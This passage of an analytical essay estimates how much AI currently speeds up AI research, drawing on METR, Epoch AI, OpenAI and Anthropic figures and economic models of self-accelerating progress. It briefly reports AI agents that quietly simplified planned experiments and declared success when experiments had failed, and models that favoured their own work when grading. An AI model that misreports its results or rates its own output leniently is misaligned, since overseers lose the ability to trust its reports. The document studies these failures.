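This gap may matter less in AI development than in mathematics. It is a weakness in mathematics because mathematicians mainly want to know why a theorem is true. An AI company can use a training method that nobody understands, as long as it reliably produces better models.

### Why experiments are harder than proofs

A perfect checker such as Lean makes unreliable attempts useful. If a model solves a particular problem in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success, and Lean will identify the successes.

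Now suppose the 500 attempts are ideas for training better models, and the check is a small experiment that approves every good idea but also one in twenty bad ones. About five good ideas pass, along with about 25 bad ones. Someone then has to separate them with larger experiments, which take money and computing time. The model is equally capable in both cases, but in the second it produces a list of candidates that are mostly wrong.

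Experimental researchers also care about sizes that theorists can ignore. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat brute force only above 10^10000 variables, according to Voss. Both algorithms refute the hypothesis, because it concerns how the work grows as puzzles get larger without limit, but neither will solve any practical puzzle faster. An AI laboratory needs a method that helps at the size of its next model, and a trick that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one.

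The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning about AI research. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Kai Williams is less sure, and thinks the kind of intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

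Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for the parts of AI research that have a quick and reliable test. If a model rewrites training software, researchers can time the new version and check that its outputs match the old one's. The argument is weaker for a new way of training models to handle unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can test that only with benchmarks, and a model can improve on a benchmark without improving at what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

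### Work without an answer key

Even in programming, AI-written code that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written changes. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

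Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR scored the models against that figure instead of 100%. Some of the AI's changes failed to fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore does not present the result as a fixed limit on what models can do, and today's models would probably do better. The study does show that automatic tests overstated the amount of usable work by about a factor of two. Training models to pass such tests will not necessarily correct this, because the tests do not detect which passing work is unusable.

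Mistakes have more time to build up over a whole research project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. The attempts used six AI agents, each responsible for a stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiment. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

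Some of the faults Trehan and Chopra list are ordinary technical problems, such as losing track of earlier decisions during a long task. Others are more worrying in a scientist. When a planned method proved difficult to build, the agents drifted towards something simpler, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. They also announced success when the experiment had plainly failed. A student who did this would have to answer to a supervisor, but in an automated pipeline the next agent may build on the false result.

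Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models are now old. Hong's November 2026 study for Epoch AI is better evidence about current models. People marked the results by hand. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its own work, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults of design and judgement resemble the weak experimental design that Trehan and Chopra saw in older models. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes the faults harder to fix by adding more AI, because a model reviewing its own report may approve parts that a human editor would send back.

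Epoch AI is one organisation, and it mostly gathers data, analyses it and explains the results. A laboratory that trains models does more programming, and the same models may be better at that. But it also has to decide which of its results deserve attention, and there is no obvious reason why models would do this better in a laboratory than at Epoch AI.

### Research taste

Taste, the skill of choosing what is worth pursuing, is valuable in AI research because laboratories have more ideas than they can test. Suppose one idea in twenty is good, and a team can try ten a year at full scale. If the team picks at random, it will find a good idea about once every two years. If one in five of its picks is good, it will find two a year and progress four times as fast on the same budget.

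Favaro and Clark (2026) report in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's choice of the next step in a piece of research was better than the human researcher's 64% of the time. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a score of 64% corresponds to an advantage of about 100 points, which is a real advantage, though the weaker player still wins often.

The comparison is about the choice of next step, which is a narrower decision than whether to start the project at all. A win rate also doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. A researcher could choose worse in most of the small decisions and still do better overall by abandoning a hopeless approach three months earlier. The win rate also depends on which moments the comparison includes. Someone who has just followed a false lead is easier to beat than someone whose project is going well, so a 64% win rate at difficult moments would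 not imply the same rate over a whole project. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Even with these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no taste. If they had none, the researchers should have won easily. A more modest reading is that models can often recognise a sensible next step when they can see the project so far, but are less reliable when they must plan the whole study and interpret its results.

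An earlier episode fits this reading. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Noticing that a failed attempt has produced something publishable is part of research taste, though a person had again supplied the original question.

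Research also involves judging which problems are within reach, and Claude did this badly. Mowshowitz recounts that when asked about the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Experienced forecasters did little better. They had given a 10% chance that at least one more of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, would be solved by the end of the year. A researcher who trusted either estimate would have worked on something else.

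### What the test scores predict

Hong's study allows a direct check on how well scores predict research ability, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index captured everything that Epoch AI's work requires, the two models should have earned similar marks on the study's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The tasks were few and came from one employer, so the exact gap may not carry over to other work, but it is large for two models with such similar index scores.

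Yuen's question supports the same conclusion. About a month before OpenAI's system proved the theorem, Yuen gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, was already close to the maximum score on GPQA. OpenAI may have used far more computing power than Yuen did, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. But it does show that AI systems with near-perfect exam scores can either fail or succeed on the same research question.

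The scores are more informative over longer periods. GPT-4 did badly on GPQA and solved no famous conjectures, and the models that have solved such conjectures came after GPQA was saturated. Research requires knowledge and step-by-step reasoning, so a model that fails expert exams is unlikely to do much research. Once every leading model passes, the exams can no longer show which is best at research.

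Expert scores are therefore a good guide to whether a model can follow a field's literature, apply known methods and solve a clearly stated problem whose answer someone can check. They are a fair guide to whether it can find errors in other people's arguments, which draws on the same knowledge. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

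The scores are a poor guide to whether a model can keep a long project on course, tell a failed experiment from a successful one, or pick the finding that matters. They give almost no information about whether it can choose what to work on. An AI laboratory can therefore expect the most help when it knows what it wants and can measure the result, as with making training software faster. It should expect less when the hard part is deciding which experiment to run.

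## How much AI already speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how their own researchers use AI, and nearly all of those figures rose steeply in 2026. Some measure inputs, such as spending on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Others count finished tasks or lines of code. None measures how much sooner a better model arrives because AI helped to make it, which matters most for the pace of AI. Measures that come closer to this generally show smaller gains.

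### Machine hours and money

Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of one agent running) per human workday, according to OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

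In November OpenAI published a second post under the same title. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's usage was $2,400 a day. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

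The number of hours agents run is a poor measure of how much work they do. An agent that watches a training run all day counts as a full agent-workday, though a person would have glanced at the charts only a few times. If three agents attempt the same repair, the hours of all three count, though the researcher keeps only one repair. Spending is slightly better evidence, because OpenAI could sell that computing power to customers and evidently thinks its researchers make good use of it. But the researchers don't pay for it, so they have little reason to avoid using agents for trivial jobs.

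OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but it notes that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway. A drop in requests for help from colleagues is harder to attribute to extra compute. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell. Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which frees time for both the researchers who needed help and the colleagues who gave it.

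### The tasks that agents finish

Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers changed what they delegated over the same period. If they had stopped delegating tasks that the agents had no chance of completing, the success rate would have risen even with the same models.

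Success rates varied widely around the averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

A success rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. With a 79% success rate, the researcher spends half an hour checking each attempt and has to do about one task in five by hand. That averages 1.1 hours per task, so the work goes about 2.7 times faster. With a 25% success rate, the average is 2.75 hours, and the work goes only 9% faster. If checking took a full hour at that success rate, delegating the task would waste time. By the same arithmetic, the rise from 23% to 46% increases the speed-up from about 1.07 times to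 1.4 times, which is useful but much less than a doubling.

Many successes also needed human help. For its September post, OpenAI had an AI system judge the outcomes of its researchers' agent sessions and left out sessions with unclear outcomes. In the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of AI R&D, using Epoch AI's list, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers interviewed for the November post still complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about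 pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it hopes to have a full automated researcher by 2028. But it does not expect overall progress to keep pace with its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and a lack of compute may also slow them down.

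### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic had reported a factor of eight for the second quarter, and called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

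The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic works. If engineers took as long to review Claude's code as they used to take to write their own, Claude could write every line and the company would be no faster. Something like this is already happening to a degree, since The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader estimate, covering all of the company's AI R&D. It estimates that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how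 staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

"Led" means AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt and a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. None of the work reached AL5, but over 90% was at the collaboration level or higher.

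One weakness is that Claude graded its own contribution, and Hong's study found that models tend to prefer their own work. The index also counts only tasks that have reached AL4. If most tasks were just short of AL4 in February and some had moved just past it by August, the share would rise sharply even though the work had changed only slightly. The rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence of growing autonomy, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times more useful.

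### Amdahl's law

To turn a share of the work into a speed-up, one has to assume something about the rest of the work. The usual starting point is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show how much a program could gain from extra processors. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

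1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, 26 of them on tasks that Claude can lead. If Claude did those tasks instantly, the project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did them ten times faster, the project would be about 1.31 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant therefore adds little as long as the other three-quarters of the work takes the same time.

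This calculation assumes that all the work is necessary, that researchers still do the same tasks in the same proportions, and that AI gives no help with the other 74%. The last assumption is false at Anthropic, where Claude collaborates on most of the remaining work. If Claude left a tenth of the work untouched, made the 64% on which it collaborates 1.5 times faster and completed the 26% instantly, the whole job would go 1.9 times faster. The 1.5 is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published a speed-up for collaborative work, but it shows that modest help with most of the job can matter more than full automation of a quarter of it.

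Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, which is too strict because people can replace slow tasks with ones that AI does quickly. A researcher who has time to build only one version of an experiment might spend a week deciding which version to build. If an agent can build ten versions overnight, it may be better to skip that week of thought and compare the results.

Other facts lower the true figure. Somebody has to supervise the work that Claude leads, which takes time. Some of that work may also be unnecessary and done only because Claude made it so easy, and finishing such work sooner does not bring the next model closer.

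### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to allow for this reorganisation. Kwa argued that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied an uplift of more than two for its researchers, meaning that AI helped as much as making all of them more than twice as fast at everything would.

The argument starts with what a researcher produces, which Kwa divides into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that the new code is as good, line for line, as the old. In the simplest standard model from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's total output is

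*Y* = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

In the Cobb-Douglas model, if code rises by a factor of eight and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.83. Amdahl's law gives a lower figure because it assumes that code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. If half the work goes eight times faster, output rises by a factor of only 1.78, and it can never more than double, however fast that half goes. The Cobb-Douglas figure is higher because that model assumes a researcher can benefit from extra code even when the amount of other work doesn't change.

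Extra code may be much less useful than that, so Kwa varied how easily code could substitute for other work. Economists call this measure σ. It is 0 when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher when one can more easily replace the other. Kwa assumes throughout that researchers divide their time optimally.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
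|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same in all three rows because each is based on the same eightfold increase in code. If extra code is not much use, sensible researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they would move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough for the eightfold increase.

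If σ were 0, the case Amdahl's law describes, code output could not have more than doubled even if coding took no time. Kwa concludes that Anthropic's researchers are not working in fixed proportions. This follows only if they wrote the extra code because it was useful.

The uplift is this stable partly by luck. For a code increase of *M*, with half of the time originally spent coding, Kwa shows that a small change in σ from 1 changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

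¼ × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, so *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. Anthropic's factor of eight happens to be close to that.

The estimated uplift depends much more on σ when the factor is far from eight. For Anthropic's newer figure of 45, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12 when σ is 2. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and no other research measure that Anthropic or OpenAI has published rose that fast. The most likely explanation is that lines of code have become a worse measure of useful work since Kwa wrote.

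Even for the second quarter, Kwa accepts that some of the code was probably worth less than earlier code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, described below, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that lowers the uplift to about two. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the later growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

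Researchers may also write code that they barely need. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had agents diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. Some researchers may also spend more time on code because working with agents is fun.

Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems together could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. Rush also objects to drawing such a firm conclusion from a single metric. Rush's numbers are reasonable too, and Anthropic would have to examine what its code is for to settle the question.

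AI speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up researchers, because experiments need compute as well as people. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times faster, and Rush's figure of 1.6 would make it about 1.3 times faster.

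Anthropic's estimate is higher than both of these figures. In a report published in August, it estimated that AI made its research less than twice as fast. A private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate of just below two times, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to have overestimated the gain than underestimated it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

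### Asking people and timing them

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI research today. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points on tasks they had just finished, which is a good reason to be careful with every survey since.

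METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

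The same problem would be worse inside an AI company, where researchers rely on agents all day. METR also studied 5,305 agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times (METR, 2026). Unlike the trial, these figures err toward overstating the speedup. Epoch AI notes of its own similar study that, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, rather than taking longer to produce the same output.

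In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It asked about speed and value separately, because someone might build an elaborate data dashboard ten times faster even if it isn't worth much. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

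METR's own staff estimated smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

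The 2025 trial offers a rough check on the survey because the two overlap in time. Looking back, the median respondent said AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown. The groups were different, and value is not the same as speed. Still, if respondents overestimated the 2025 gain by that much, the true gain in 2026 is probably nearer the bottom of the 1.4 to 2 range than the top.

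Staff at AI companies give higher figures. In the April 2026 system card released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a Slack poll of 130 people, whose typical answer was a fourfold gain. Kwa takes this to mean their output as a whole, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes it to mean coding and thinks the staff probably overestimated it. In the same document, Anthropic said the speedup in its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling and came mostly from engineering work, not research judgement.

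Compute does not quite reconcile those two statements, because under Greenblatt's rule a true fourfold uplift would make research about 2.1 times faster, more than double. Either compute matters even more than the rule allows, or the poll overstated the gain. The second explanation fits METR's findings. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

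In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If they meant it, the remaining 60% of the team with agents would be worth at least as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, so this is also only an opinion. But the question is harder to answer carelessly, because it makes people weigh agents against something whose value they know. The result is much closer to METR's survey than to Anthropic's poll.

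### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity in ordinary software development by up to 180%, but raised releases by only 30%. Most of the extra coding therefore never became software that users could install. Downloads did not rise in line with releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

These figures suggest that Kwa's square root may overstate the uplift. In the Cobb-Douglas model, multiplying code by 2.8 and releases by only 1.3 implies an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of about 1.7. The comparison is loose because 180% is the top of a range, and releasing an app takes design, testing and marketing that a training experiment does not need. Researchers can also learn from code that they run once and throw away.

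At an AI company, the equivalent of a release is an improvement that makes it into the training of the next main model. OpenAI describes a series of steps leading up to this: researchers design the improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and combine it with other successful ideas. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many improvements complete these steps each year, with or without AI.

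## When AI's help makes progress speed up by itself

The idea that AI progress could speed itself up goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

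It follows that each machine would be a better designer than the last, but improvements would not necessarily come faster, because each one may also be harder to find. Suppose each machine does research 10% faster than its predecessor, but the next improvement takes 20% more research to find. Each generation then takes about 9% longer to arrive than the one before, and progress slows. If the next improvement takes only 5% more research, each generation takes less time than the one before, and progress speeds up. Good didn't compare these two rates, but economists have since tried to do so with real data.

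### How quickly ideas get harder to find

They usually start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, algorithmic efficiency *A* rises at a rate proportional to

*L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, and the exponent *λ* sets how strongly the pace of progress depends on it. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If *λ* is 0.5, the same doubling raises the pace by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

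The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were 0, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes the same team twice as long as the doubling before. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of discoveries that can't be made again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

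The ratio of *λ* to *β* is easier to estimate than either parameter alone, because neither can be observed directly. Dividing the formula by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. This rate stays constant only if *λ* times the growth rate of research effort equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency. So when efficiency has grown steadily for some years, its growth rate divided by that of research effort equals *λ*/*β*. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

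In this model, a fixed number of human researchers makes smaller and smaller percentage gains over time whenever *β* is above 0. This matches the history of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

### Adding AI to the research team

AI changes the model because research effort no longer has to come from people. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour and training compute fixed to test whether this loop could accelerate progress by itself.

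The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let *p* be the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *q* the elasticity of research effort to capability. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises research effort by *pq*%, so effort grows in proportion to *A*^(*pq*). Putting that in place of *L* in the Jones formula, efficiency rises at a rate proportional to

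*A*^(1 − *β* + *λpq*)

The exponent is the total elasticity. If this elasticity is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. At exactly 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the last, and at 1.5, each takes 29% less time than the last.

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever *λpq* is greater than *β*, which is the same as

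(*λ*/*β*) × *q* × *p* > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop, which equals the return to research multiplied by how much research effort gains from capability and by how much capability gains from better algorithms. A low value for any of the three can therefore keep the loop below the threshold.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research to be about 1. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments also roughly tripled.

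To link algorithms to capability, they compare scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the models' training compute. They assume that an improvement in algorithms raises capability as much as the same percentage increase in training compute. This gives a *p* of about 6.5, so each extra ECI point requires algorithms that are about 15% better, and tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

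There is almost no direct evidence for *q*, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to speed up by itself. With a return of 1 and a *p* of 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new ECI point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

Gaining one point requires algorithms that are 15% better, and with a return of 1, finding the next 15% at the same pace takes 15% more research effort. If the new model adds more than 15% to research effort, the next point comes sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

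Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain per point over a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 9%. (Sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply to about 4.) This is well short of 15%, which suggests that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. To reach the 15% threshold, research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

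The result is sensitive to its inputs. The first row of the table is Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and the other three use different numbers in the same formula. All four rows assume that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uplift over 16 ECI points | Added research effort per point | Threshold | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
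| 3 times | 2 times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4% | 7% | 0.59 |

A twofold uplift is closer to what most of the surveys and trials support, and it gives the feedback loop about a quarter of the strength required for progress to speed up by itself. The tenfold growth in the lower rows comes from a February 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers the whole process of building a model rather than just pretraining. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. AI progress would then already be accelerating by itself with a fourfold uplift. That conclusion holds as long as efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year.

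There are two good reasons to doubt the third row. First, the fourfold figure is for researchers' own output, and by Greenblatt's rule it makes research as a whole only 2.1 times faster. That is about 5% per point, below even the lower threshold. Second, AI may have produced part of the tenfold growth. In that case, research inputs more than tripled, and the return is lower than 2.1. If inputs grew fivefold a year, the threshold would go back up to about 11%.

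Cunningham and colleagues say their estimates are rough. They cannot accurately measure the growth of research inputs because they don't know how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. They also cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, in which case better algorithms and more compute are not interchangeable and the figure of 6.5 may be wrong. In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

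The most important caveat is that 9% is an average over 16 points, and the value of a point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the early points added almost nothing, the latest ones must have added more than 9%. So the newest models could already be above the threshold even if the average is below it. That depends on how much the next point adds, which nobody has measured.

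A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose its strength is 0.56 and a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 1%. In the model, the better algorithms they find add another 0.56% of research effort from AI, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and experimental compute keep growing steadily, algorithmic efficiency will eventually grow at about 2.3 times the rate it would have reached without AI's help. At a strength of 0.28 the figure is 1.4 times, and at 0.9 it is ten times. Progress could therefore become very fast without becoming self-sustaining, as long as companies kept adding people and chips.

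### Why no particular level of capability sets it off

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by another route. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI improvements, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than its own size in further improvement. The formula is

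reproduction number = gain × share passed on / growing difficulty

The gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The share passed on is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. The growing difficulty is how much harder the improvement makes it to find another improvement.

Suppose a better model could make research 12% more productive, but a quarter of the benefit is lost because reviewers cannot keep up with its output. The real gain is 9%. If the next improvement is also 10% harder to find, the reproduction number is 0.9, and the effect of each improvement fades. Now suppose the company reorganises its reviews so that 90% of the benefit gets through. With the same model, the real gain rises to 10.8% and the reproduction number to 1.08, which is above the threshold of 1.

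The threshold therefore doesn't have to lie at any particular level of capability. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that all start AI at the same level and vary only the size of the gain. They run until AI reaches AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Burtsev chose both of these points for illustration.

| Size of the gain | Reproduction number at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
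|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and nobody has measured the gain, the share passed on or the growing difficulty in a real laboratory. But the simulations show that AI systems of equal capability can be on either side of the threshold. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 for a while, then drops back below it well before AGI. Even a gain of 0.5, which never comes near the threshold, brings AGI forward by more than two years.

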